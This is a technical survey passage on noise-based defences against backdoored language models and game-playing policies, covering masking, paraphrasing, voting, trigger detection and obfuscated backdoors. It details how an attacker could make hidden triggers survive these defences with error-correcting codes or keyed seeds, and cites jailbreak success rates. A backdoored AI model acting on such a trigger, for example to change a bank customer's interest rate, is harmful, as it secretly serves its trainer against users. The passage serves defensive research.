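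The gap exists because the bound also has to cover triggers that change the model's answer if even one of their tokens is left unmasked. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a model with such a trigger in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. If the sender puts trigger tokens in k positions, at least one survives in a share 1 − m^k of the copies, exactly the amount the bound allows. Extra tokens make this kind of trigger harder to mask, but they make an exact-match trigger easier to mask. A defender who assumes nothing about the base model has to allow for both kinds.

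Triggers planted by training often still work when they are altered. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that backdoored language models also responded to alternative trigger words, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The exact-match calculation would therefore overestimate how often noise disables these backdoors.

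Masking also handles inserted text badly. A trigger at the start of a prompt pushes every later token into a new position, so all of them count as changed. Random deletion avoids this. If the noise deletes each token with probability m, it removes all k inserted tokens with probability m^k, and what remains has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the original prompt. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion with an adaptable rate.

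#### What a code changes

A coded trigger still works when some of its tokens are lost. Masking disrupts a code less than flipping bits does, because the decoder can see which symbols are missing.

Suppose the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so that a freely chosen token carries 16 bits. A 512-bit signature then fills 32 tokens, and at 30% masking, all 32 stay visible in about one in 90,000 masked copies. With a Reed–Solomon code, Snoogle can spread the signature over 60 tokens so that any 32 of them are enough to recover it. The trigger then works in more than 99% of the copies.

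Masking a fraction m of the tokens forces the key holder to make the trigger at least 1/(1 − m) times as long, which is only 1.4 times at 30% masking and 10 times at 90%. The key holder's main difficulty is that sixty arbitrary tokens look like gibberish. If the prompt has to read normally and each word can hide one bit, a 512-bit signature takes at least 732 words at 30% masking and 5,120 at 90%. A bank could make hiding the signature much harder by limiting the length of application letters.

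### Keyed triggers hidden in prompts

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, design a backdoor that withstands inspection of all the weights. They assume that honest companies also scramble their models with indistinguishability obfuscation before delivery, for example to protect trade secrets. The trigger for a language model is a secret string of bits, the seed, which the sender hides in the prompt. The delivered program contains an honest model, a malicious model and a stored string y, and it treats each prompt as follows:

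1. Extract the hidden bits from the prompt.
2. Feed them to a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short seed into a longer string that looks random.
3. If the result equals y, answer with the malicious model. Otherwise, answer with the honest one.

Inspection fails because no efficient test can tell a y that the generator produced from a truly random one. If y were truly random, almost certainly no seed would produce it, so the malicious model would never run and the program would compute the same function as the honest model alone. Obfuscation makes two programs of similar size that compute the same function indistinguishable.

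Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a method for hiding the seed exists but do not construct one. They offer typos as an illustration, with the standard spelling of a word standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. They require only that the bits can be recovered from the unaltered prompt, so noise would be very effective against a seed hidden without an error-correcting code. If a 128-bit seed occupies 128 words, hiding each word with 10% probability leaves the seed intact in about one copy in 700,000.

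Unlike a signature, the seed is the same for every prompt, so it could be copied from one prompt to another. Kalavasis and colleagues leave preventing this to future work. A fixed seed also makes the trigger easier to encode, because no signed message has to survive the noise.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) build a cryptographic check into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If the check needs every trigger token intact, masking tokens should disable it at the same rate as any other exact-match trigger.

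#### Rewriting the prompt

Kalavasis and colleagues run no experiments, but they suggest having another language model correct the typos in each prompt as a defence. They expect that a modified attack could get around this. For example, the sender could hide the bits in the choice between correctly spelled synonyms.

A full paraphrase would remove many of those choices too. *CluCERT* (2025) partly paraphrases the input by masking random words and filling the gaps with words of similar meaning, then returns the majority label.

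The overlap argument also applies to paraphrasing. If a trusted model randomly paraphrases every prompt, replacing x with x′ changes the vote by at most the total variation distance between their paraphrase distributions, whatever the base model. However, the defender would have to know this distance for every x′ that a sender might submit, and there is no formula for it, unlike for masking. A paraphraser that preserves meaning will also preserve a trigger that is part of the meaning, such as a particular topic.

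### How much masking a language model tolerates

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B on partly masked prompts, then measured its accuracy at different masking rates. When running the model, they mask tokens by blocking the rest of the network from using information from them, and they never mask fixed parts such as the system prompt. If the network comes from an untrusted supplier, it would be safer to replace the tokens before the network receives them, in case the supplier built a way around the mask.

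The table gives their accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. The other columns are calculated. The third assumes that all copies agree. The fourth shows how often a nine-token trigger would survive if it needed all nine tokens. That length comes from *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which studies a model that switches from English to French after nine particular Latin tokens.

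| Tokens hidden | MMLU accuracy | Changed tokens a certificate can cover | Nine-token exact-match trigger survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 68.3% | 0 | 39% |
| 30% | 67.9% | 0 | 4% |
| 50% | 65.8% | 0 | 0.2% |
| 70% | 56.1% | 1 | 0.002% |
| 80% | 48.6% | 3 | practically never |
| 90% | 34.2% | 6 | practically never |

Hiding 30% of the tokens barely reduces accuracy and would stop the exact-match trigger in 96% of the copies, easily enough to win a vote among them. However, certifying even six tokens lowers accuracy to close to the 25% expected from guessing.

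Cheng and colleagues report much larger certified changes, such as a median of eight tokens at 30% masking, but these rest on an error. Let ρ be the probability that no changed token is visible. Their proof requires the leading answer to be ahead by more than 2(1 − ρ), but their theorem and algorithm require only more than 1 − 2ρ. If all copies agree, the lead is 1, so the weaker condition holds whenever ρ is above zero and would certify nearly any change that masking has some chance of hiding.

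Their attack results do not depend on the certificate. The attacks were jailbreaks, prompts designed to get answers that a model's safety training should prevent. A method that searches for effective strings of text succeeded 84.2% of the time against the undefended model and 1.2% of the time at 30% masking. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that alters random characters, reduced the success rate to 3.5%, but it lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 96.5% to 74.3%, while masking lowered it only to 94.1%. The paper also calls these accuracies MMLU scores, but they are far above the 67.9% in its other table, so they are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

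None of these results come from a backdoored model. A malicious trainer could make the model bad at answering masked prompts, just as they could make one bad at handling noisy photographs. The defender can fine-tune the model on masked text to recover some of the accuracy, and should then test how accurate it is.

### A worked case with planted triggers

He and colleagues did test backdoors. In their setting, an attacker poisons a language model during pre-training, and the defender downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data. The defence combines noise in the weights with noise in the text:

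1. During fine-tuning, add Gaussian noise to the weights of the ten layers nearest the output. Afterwards, make 20 copies of the model, each with its own weight noise.
2. For each input, search for the passage whose alteration changes the model's output the most.
3. Randomly insert, delete, replace or swap tokens, with a high probability inside that passage and a low probability elsewhere.
4. Give one altered text to each of the 20 models and take the majority answer.

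The certificate has the same form as the one for masking. If the noise alters each trigger token with probability ω and the trigger has k tokens, the condition is

p − (1 − ω^k) > ½,

where p is a lower bound on the share of votes for the right answer. Because the search concentrates the noise on a short passage, the defender can use a high ω there without destroying the rest of the text. Raising ω from 0.9 to 0.99 lets the certificate cover about ten times as many tokens.

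This gain depends on the search finding the trigger. The search queries the suspect model, so the trainer can influence where the noise goes. The proof also assumes that the smoothed model gives the same answers as a cleanly trained one on clean inputs, but a defender who received the model from Snoogle can't assume this.

The reported certificates are also hard to reconcile with each other. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the largest certified change for any review is 48.6% of its tokens, but another table lists 53.8% of the reviews as certified against changes to half of their tokens. Twenty votes can also support only a weak certificate unless ω is very high. Even if all 20 agree, the defender can be 95% confident only that p is at least 0.86, which at ω = 0.9 is enough to certify against changes to four tokens.

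The table shows measured trigger success, followed by clean accuracy, on SST-2 for BERT-base, an older language model with 110 million parameters. RIPPLe, LWP and BadPre are methods of planting the backdoor.

| Defence | RIPPLe | LWP | BadPre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.3% / 91.7% | 89.4% / 91.7% | 87.2% / 91.7% |
| Random word substitution (SAFER) | 61.3% / 83.0% | 57.9% / 83.8% | 54.2% / 84.5% |
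| Random masking (RanMASK) | 58.4% / 83.2% | 55.2% / 84.1% | 51.3% / 84.8% |
| Several kinds of word edits (Text-CRS) | 55.8% / 83.8% | 52.7% / 84.5% | 48.9% / 85.2% |
| Method of He and colleagues | 45.1% / 82.4% | 34.3% / 85.7% | 18.6% / 91.6% |

Plain masking and substitution lower accuracy by about 7 to 9 points and still let the trigger work more than half the time. The example triggers in He and colleagues' paper are single fragments such as "mn" and "cf". A one-token trigger stays visible in most noisy copies of the input unless the noise hides more than half of the text, which may explain the high success rates. A fifty-token signature would survive the same noise far less often.

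The targeted search seems to contribute only part of the improvement. Removing targeted randomization of the text raised RIPPLe's success rate from 45.1% to 48.7%, and removing the weight noise raised it to 51.1%. With the full method on LLaMA3-8B, RIPPLe's success rate was 26.8% and clean accuracy was 89.8%.

He and colleagues also tried triggers spread over about 30% of the text. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, the defence reduced the trigger's success rate from 91.2% to 42.1%, and clean accuracy was 84.9%. Altering a few words often leaves a sentence's structure recognizable.

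### Masking one token at a time to find the trigger

Masking can also help the defender locate a trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write by filling in many blanks at once instead of adding one token after another. These models can process prompts that contain blanks without special preparation. In one poisoned model, adding "Please" to a coding request could produce a command that deletes files.

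UNMASK hides each prompt token in turn and scores it by multiplying two numbers. The first measures how much the predicted answer changes when the token is hidden. The second measures how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the token. It equals b/(b + c), where c is the probability the model gives the token based on the rest of the prompt, and b is the probability it gives the token when the whole prompt is blank. Hiding an important word in a question without a trigger also changes the answer, but the word usually fits its context, so it gets a lower score than a trigger.

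When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean prompts, UNMASK caught 99.3% of prompts with triggers, compared with 54.8% for the best of the older methods that Wang and colleagues adapted. After locating the trigger, the researchers used 512 clean prompts to train the model to ignore it, which cut the attack's average success rate from 95% to 1%.

An exact-match signature should be easy to find in this way, since hiding any one of its tokens switches the malicious behaviour off. A coded trigger should be much harder to find. If any 32 of its 60 tokens are enough, hiding one does not stop the trigger from working. Wang and colleagues report that UNMASK also detects triggers of several tokens, but this does not show that it detects triggers with built-in redundancy. The search of He and colleagues has the same weakness against coded triggers when it alters only a short passage.

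Removing the backdoor would also be harder. Training a model to ignore one word can work when the trigger is always that word, but a signature trigger is different for each message, so a model trained to ignore one signature may still respond to another.

### Voting when the answer is a long text

A classifier returns one of a few labels, so the defender can count its answers on noisy inputs and take the majority. This may not work when a language model returns several paragraphs, because two good answers to the same prompt can differ in almost every word. If the defender runs the model on 100 noisy copies of a prompt, each complete answer may occur only once, leaving no majority. The answers also can't be averaged in any useful way.

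The defender could instead average the next-token probabilities across the noisy copies, choose a token, and repeat. This produces a single text, but the certificate weakens with every token. If k prompt tokens change, the distribution of each next token can shift by up to 1 − m^k, and the distribution of a T-token answer by up to 1 − m^(kT). At m = 0.9, changing one prompt token can shift the distribution of a fifty-token answer by up to 0.995.

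Drawing one masked copy and returning the model's complete answer to it avoids this growth. The model receives only the masked prompt, so the distribution of the whole answer shifts by at most 1 − m^k, however long the answer is. At 30% masking, one draw would stop nearly all exact-match triggers of fifty tokens. But without a vote across copies to correct bad draws, a trigger that survives in 10% of the copies lets the attacker control 10% of the answers.

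Published defences usually vote on a property of the answer instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, which runs the model on N altered prompts, checks whether each answer counts as jailbroken, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. The defence by Cheng and colleagues votes on whether the model refuses or complies. Tests by He and colleagues also covered stories and dialogue, where their defence cut trigger success from about 90% to 28.4% and 25.7% respectively, but they do not explain how they combine the 20 models' outputs into one text.

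SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once at least k of its characters change. If each of N altered prompts independently has probability α of changing that many characters, the chance that the defence holds is the chance that at least half of the prompts do so. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that real jailbreaks do not have such a sharp cutoff. It estimates from experiments how quickly their success rate declines as more characters change, and warns that these estimates may not apply to other attacks and models.

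For an exact-match signature, the original assumption holds with k = 1. If the signature takes up 100 characters and the noise changes 5% of characters, about 99.4% of the noisy copies lose the signature. The assumption fails for small k if the trigger is coded, and the key holder can choose how much damage the trigger tolerates.

A vote on one property of the output protects only that property. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read application letters and write replies. It can vote on whether each reply approves the loan and send a random reply from the majority side. If a trigger survives in 40% of the copies and changes the interest rate but not the approval, the vote is unanimous, and the customer has a 40% chance of getting the rate Snoogle chose. To prevent this, the bank also has to use software that did not come from Snoogle to extract the rate from each reply and vote on it.

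## Noise on observed actions

A policy for repeated dealings takes as input the history of other agents' moves, so its trigger can be a sequence of perfectly legal moves. Such histories differ from images in several ways that matter for smoothing:

- There are few possible moves, often just two, so noise can't blur a move slightly. It either leaves the move alone or replaces it with another.
- A single move can decide the right answer, so the assumption that the truth changes little between neighbouring inputs fails.
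- The history grows. If noise alters one move in ten, a history of 200 moves contains about 20 false ones.
- The party who planted the trigger may be one of the players. This player chooses real moves, so there is no clean history close to the triggered one that smoothing could recover.

### A vote in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

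Suppose a neural network is supposed to cooperate with faithful partners, but its trainer may have hidden a backdoor in it, so that a certain sequence of partner moves makes it defect. To smooth the policy, someone other than the trainer makes many copies of the partner's history before each round, flips each past move in each copy with probability 0.1, runs the network on every copy and plays the majority move.

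An exact-match trigger of k moves survives in a fraction 0.9^k of the copies. A seven-move trigger survives in 48% of them, so the majority vote removes its effect, but a six-move trigger survives in 53% and still determines the result. Because 48% is so close to half, removing the seven-move trigger's effect 99% of the time takes about 2,900 copies.

The same noise affects the policy's ordinary rule, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move. That move is correct in 90% of the copies, so the vote does almost no harm. Even with 15 copies, the vote gets the move wrong about three times in 100,000.

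The Grim policy cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects forever. After seven rounds with a partner that has always cooperated, 52% of the noisy copies contain a false defection, so the majority vote is to defect. Two smoothed Grim policies therefore start defecting on each other in round eight. Over 200 rounds, each scores about 214 points instead of the 600 it would get if both always cooperated.

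| Rule in the base policy | True history | Copies that give the same answer as the true history | Result of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | Any | 90% | Unchanged |
| Defect after two defections in a row | Any | At least 81% | Unchanged |
| Grim | Six faithful rounds | 53% | Cooperates |
| Grim | Seven faithful rounds | 48% | Punishes a faithful partner |
| Exact trigger of six moves | Trigger played | 53% | Trigger works |
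| Exact trigger of seven moves | Trigger played | 48% | Trigger fails |
| Exact trigger of 20 moves | Trigger played | 12% | Trigger fails |

Grim and the seven-move trigger fail at the same point because both require an exact match. Grim cooperates only if every past move was cooperative, and the trigger works only if all its moves are intact. If the noise flips each move with probability p, each condition still holds after k rounds in a share (1 − p)^k of the noisy copies. If the noise breaks an exact trigger of k moves in enough copies to outvote the rest, it therefore also makes Grim defect after k rounds at the latest, even if every actual move was cooperative.

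A defender who knows how the policy is supposed to behave can do better by only flipping defections to cooperation. The history of a partner who always cooperates then stays unchanged, so Grim keeps cooperating. A single real defection survives in 90% of the copies, so Grim still punishes it. An exact trigger with seven or more defections is still outvoted. But this noise doesn't help against triggers with few defections, and it would distort a policy that rewards a partner for an exact number of cooperative moves.

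Raising p doesn't help much against very short triggers. A three-move trigger loses the vote only if p is above 0.2, and a one-move trigger only if p is above one half, a level at which tit-for-tat fails too. But short triggers are easy to find by trying every sequence, since there are only 64 sequences of six moves.

### Acting on a single noisy reading

The defender could save computation by drawing one noisy copy per round and playing whatever the policy answers. For tit-for-tat this is much worse than voting. If both players use tit-for-tat and each misreads the other's last move with probability 0.1, the probability that a player cooperates after t rounds of noisy readings is

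½ + ½ · 0.8^t.

This is 55% after ten rounds and is soon practically 50%. All four combinations of moves are then equally likely, and the average score falls from 3 points per round to 2.25.

*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the same drop to the scores of random play in tournaments where about one move in ten goes wrong. In its experiments, players sometimes make the wrong move instead of misreading their opponent's, but the paper notes this makes little difference to the results. Noise does less harm to more generous rules, such as defecting only after the opponent defects twice in a row, but these rules are easier to exploit.

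With a single noisy reading, as with a single masked prompt, a trigger works whenever it survives the noise. The 20-move trigger still works 12% of the time, though it almost never changes the result of a vote over several readings. One defection may be enough to ruin cooperation with an unforgiving partner.

### Long games leave room for a code

The key holder can also use the length of the game to protect the trigger from noise, most simply by playing the trigger more than once. If the policy reacts to the seven-move trigger anywhere in the history, playing it twice leaves at least one intact copy in 73% of the noisy histories. The 20-move trigger must be played six times, or 120 moves, to leave an intact copy in more than half of them.

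An error-tolerant pattern is more efficient. Suppose the trigger is a secret random sequence of 128 moves, and the policy accepts it even if up to 25 moves are wrong. If the noise flips one move in ten on average, the trigger still works in more than 99.9% of the noisy copies. A player who moves at random would set it off about once in a trillion attempts, so ordinary testing won't find it. The pattern fits into a game of 200 rounds, but about half of its moves are defections, which a partner would notice and may punish.

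A fresh signature takes longer to send through noisy moves. By Shannon's formula, a move that the noise flips with probability 0.1 carries at most 0.53 bits, so a 512-bit signature needs at least 964 moves. If the probability is 0.3, it needs more than 4,300.

Rogers and colleagues used coded signals of this kind to win tournaments. They entered teams of programs that recognize each other by their opening moves. Ordinary team members then let the team leader exploit them to give it a high score. The opening sequence works like a backdoor trigger because it switches a program away from its default play, although these programs contain no hidden neural backdoor.

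Without an error-correcting code, the best sequence length under noise was three moves, and two programs recognized each other 53% of the time. Rogers and colleagues then tried a standard code that turns five bits into 15 moves and tolerates three errors, which raised mutual recognition to 89%. Mutual recognition requires both programs' sequences to be recognized, so a single coded sequence is recognized about 94% of the time, compared with 21% for a 15-move sequence that must match exactly. When five team members used the code and played among 18 other players, a team member won 96% of the tournaments.

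More redundancy doesn't always help. A 14-move code that corrects one error in each half brought recognition back down to 53%, because the extra moves created more opportunities for errors. Signalling also uses rounds in which the team could be scoring.

The defender can keep a code from being hidden in the history of moves by limiting the policy's memory. If the policy receives only the last ten rounds, there are about a million possible histories, counting both players' moves, and the defender can test every one. This limit doesn't affect tit-for-tat, which uses only the partner's last move. Grim depends on whether the partner has ever defected, which the last ten rounds may not show, so the defender would have to supply a trusted record of it.

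### Backdoors that an opponent sets off by moving

Experiments in reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards, show that neural networks can learn such triggers. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, planted them in policies for four simulated contests, including races and sumo wrestling. The trigger is that the opponent stands still for a while. They built the backdoor in three steps:

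1. Train one policy to win and another to lose as quickly as possible.
2. Record games in which the victim follows the winning policy until the trigger appears and the losing policy afterwards.
3. Train a single network with memory to imitate both kinds of play.

The network has to remember the trigger after the opponent starts moving again, which is why the losing policy must lose fast.

| Contest | Victim's wins, no trigger | Victim's wins, with trigger | After further training, with trigger |
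| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race between four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Race between humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Humanoid runner against blocker | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Humanoid sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

In the humanoid race, most of the lost wins became ties, and the victim's losses fell from 52% to 21%. The backdoor therefore reliably stops the victim from winning but doesn't always make the opponent win. Training the victim on 1,000 normal games (last column) weakened the backdoor in three contests and made the victim's results slightly worse in the fourth.

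Longer triggers were mostly more effective. In the race between four-legged robots, the victim won 41% of games after a five-step pause and 5% after a 100-step pause. Wang and colleagues did not test noise. A 100-step pause repeats the same signal many times, so light noise on each observation probably wouldn't hide it.

In those experiments the attacker trained the victim, but *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker need only supply an opponent for the victim to train against. This opponent plays normally most of the time but occasionally does nothing for four steps. If the victim responds with a particular sequence of four actions, the opponent starts losing on purpose, so the victim learns that this response is rewarded. The attacker never tampers with the victim's observations, rewards or weights.

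When the opponent had a 3% probability of starting a trigger during training, success rates ranged from 31% in Pong to 91% in Boxing, both Atari video games. Networks with long-term memory were more vulnerable than those that received only the last ten frames. The most vulnerable Boxing policy's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger.

In Surround, another Atari game, an opponent that spent 30% of its steps on the four-step trigger scored as well against a clean player as one that never used it. A key holder who needs many moves for a code may therefore be able to hide them where they have little effect on the score.

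Further training against normal opponents reduced the trigger's success rate in Surround only from 83.2% to 69.5%. Liu and colleagues mention smoothing but leave it to future work. If the policy read a list of moves and needed all four exactly, flipping each move with probability 0.1 would leave the trigger intact in 66% of the noisy copies, enough to determine the majority vote. Preventing this would require a flipping probability above 0.16. Their policies actually receive video frames, however, and a learned trigger may tolerate more noise than an exact one.

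### Smoothing what an agent observes

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes the closest existing method to a smoothed policy. The agent adds Gaussian noise to each new observation and acts on the result, without taking a vote over several noisy copies. If its policy uses several recent observations, each one keeps the noise it first received.

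The certificate covers a whole episode, meaning one complete game. Suppose the smoothed agent reaches some total reward with probability p when nobody interferes. If an attacker then changes the observations by sizes ε₁, ε₂, … with

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + …) ≤ B,

the agent still reaches that reward with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). An agent that wins 95% of its games is therefore certain to win at least 74% when B = σ, but only 36% when B = 2σ.

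This resembles the certificate of Cohen and colleagues, but it needed a new proof because the attacker can watch how the agent reacts to the noise in early steps and choose later changes accordingly. The changed observations therefore no longer follow a simple Gaussian distribution. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting in this way gives the attacker no advantage in the worst case. An attacker who uses the whole budget on the first observation can do as much damage as any other. The proof assumes nothing about the policy, so it also covers backdoored policies.

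They trained agents with noise and estimated the guarantees from 10,000 episodes in each of four environments. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, and in Pong played to a single goal, these agents' guaranteed performance under any attack within the budget was better than an undefended agent's measured performance under one practical attack.

The guarantee became useless in a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 goals. To affect every round, an attacker needs a budget that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, but the agent can't tolerate a matching increase in noise. The certificate also assumes that one early change could spoil every later reward. This assumption fits Grim fairly well but is far too pessimistic for Pong, where each round starts almost afresh.

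The certificate works poorly for moves because altering one is a large change relative to the noise. If +1 stands for cooperation and −1 for defection, noise with σ = 0.78 changes the sign of a move 10% of the time. Altering one move changes the input by 2, or about 2.6σ. Even if the agent keeps its promise in 99.9% of episodes, the guaranteed rate falls to 70% after one altered move and 30% after two.

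The certificate also applies only to false observations. A real defection by the opponent changes the game and everything both players do afterwards. The agent may have good reason to respond differently, and a bound on observation errors doesn't limit how much the game then differs from one without the defection.

### Removing unfamiliar parts of an observation

In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) remove triggers without noise. The defender runs the suspect policy where nobody can trigger it, records its observations, and finds the directions in which they vary. These directions span the safe subspace. During use, the defender projects each observation onto this subspace, which removes any component outside it.

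If the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, the projection removes it whatever its size. The remaining loss in total reward is at most

L/(1 − γ)² · √v + ε.

Here L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, γ is the factor by which each step discounts future rewards, v is the variance of ordinary observations outside the subspace, and ε is an error that shrinks as the defender collects more clean observations.

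Bharti and colleagues tested this on two Atari games. In Boxing, the trigger was a large value in a byte of the game's memory that is always zero in normal play. In Breakout, it was a small square in a corner of the screen. With enough clean observations, the projection restored normal performance in both. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the method to policies that control mobile networks, under the same assumption about the trigger, and reports full recovery from as few as eight clean observations.

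An opponent's legal moves violate this assumption because the same moves occur in ordinary games, so the safe subspace includes them. Bharti and colleagues say that triggers made of an opponent's actions are outside their setting. In the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary partners sometimes defect in any given round, so the projection leaves every possible history unchanged.

A trigger doesn't have to be a move to survive the projection. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained a Breakout policy to respond to a missing tile. Tiles often disappear in Breakout, but this particular gap can't arise in normal play. The projection didn't remove the gap, and the policy kept failing. Calculating the projection also took several days, longer than training the agent.

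They suggest monitoring the network's internal activity instead. In a grid world where the trigger is a cross made of lava squares, simple classifiers trained only on clean episodes detected up to 92% of triggered episodes, with 3% false alarms. These backdoors came from ordinary training, without any measures to hide their activity.

### Searching for the opponent's moves

Other defences look for the trigger sequence. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) trains an opponent to find moves that make the suspect policy fail. In a single random environment, it found such moves within 2,000 rounds of training at least 11.6% of the time for four-legged robots and 36.6% for humanoids. By searching many environments in parallel, it separated all the backdoored policies from the clean ones. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses Monte-Carlo planning, which simulates many possible continuations of a game, to defend a policy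 while it is in use.

*BehaviorGuard* (2026), another defence that works during use, distinguishes triggers that appear in a single observation from those spread over several steps. Its example of the second kind is a sequence of four consecutive actions. Searching all sequences of that length is feasible, since there are 16 with two possible actions and about 105,000 with 18, as in Boxing.

These searches cannot feasibly find a keyed trigger of 128 moves. Random sequences practically never activate it, and a sequence that almost activates it produces the same ordinary behaviour as any other, so the results can't be used to guide the search.
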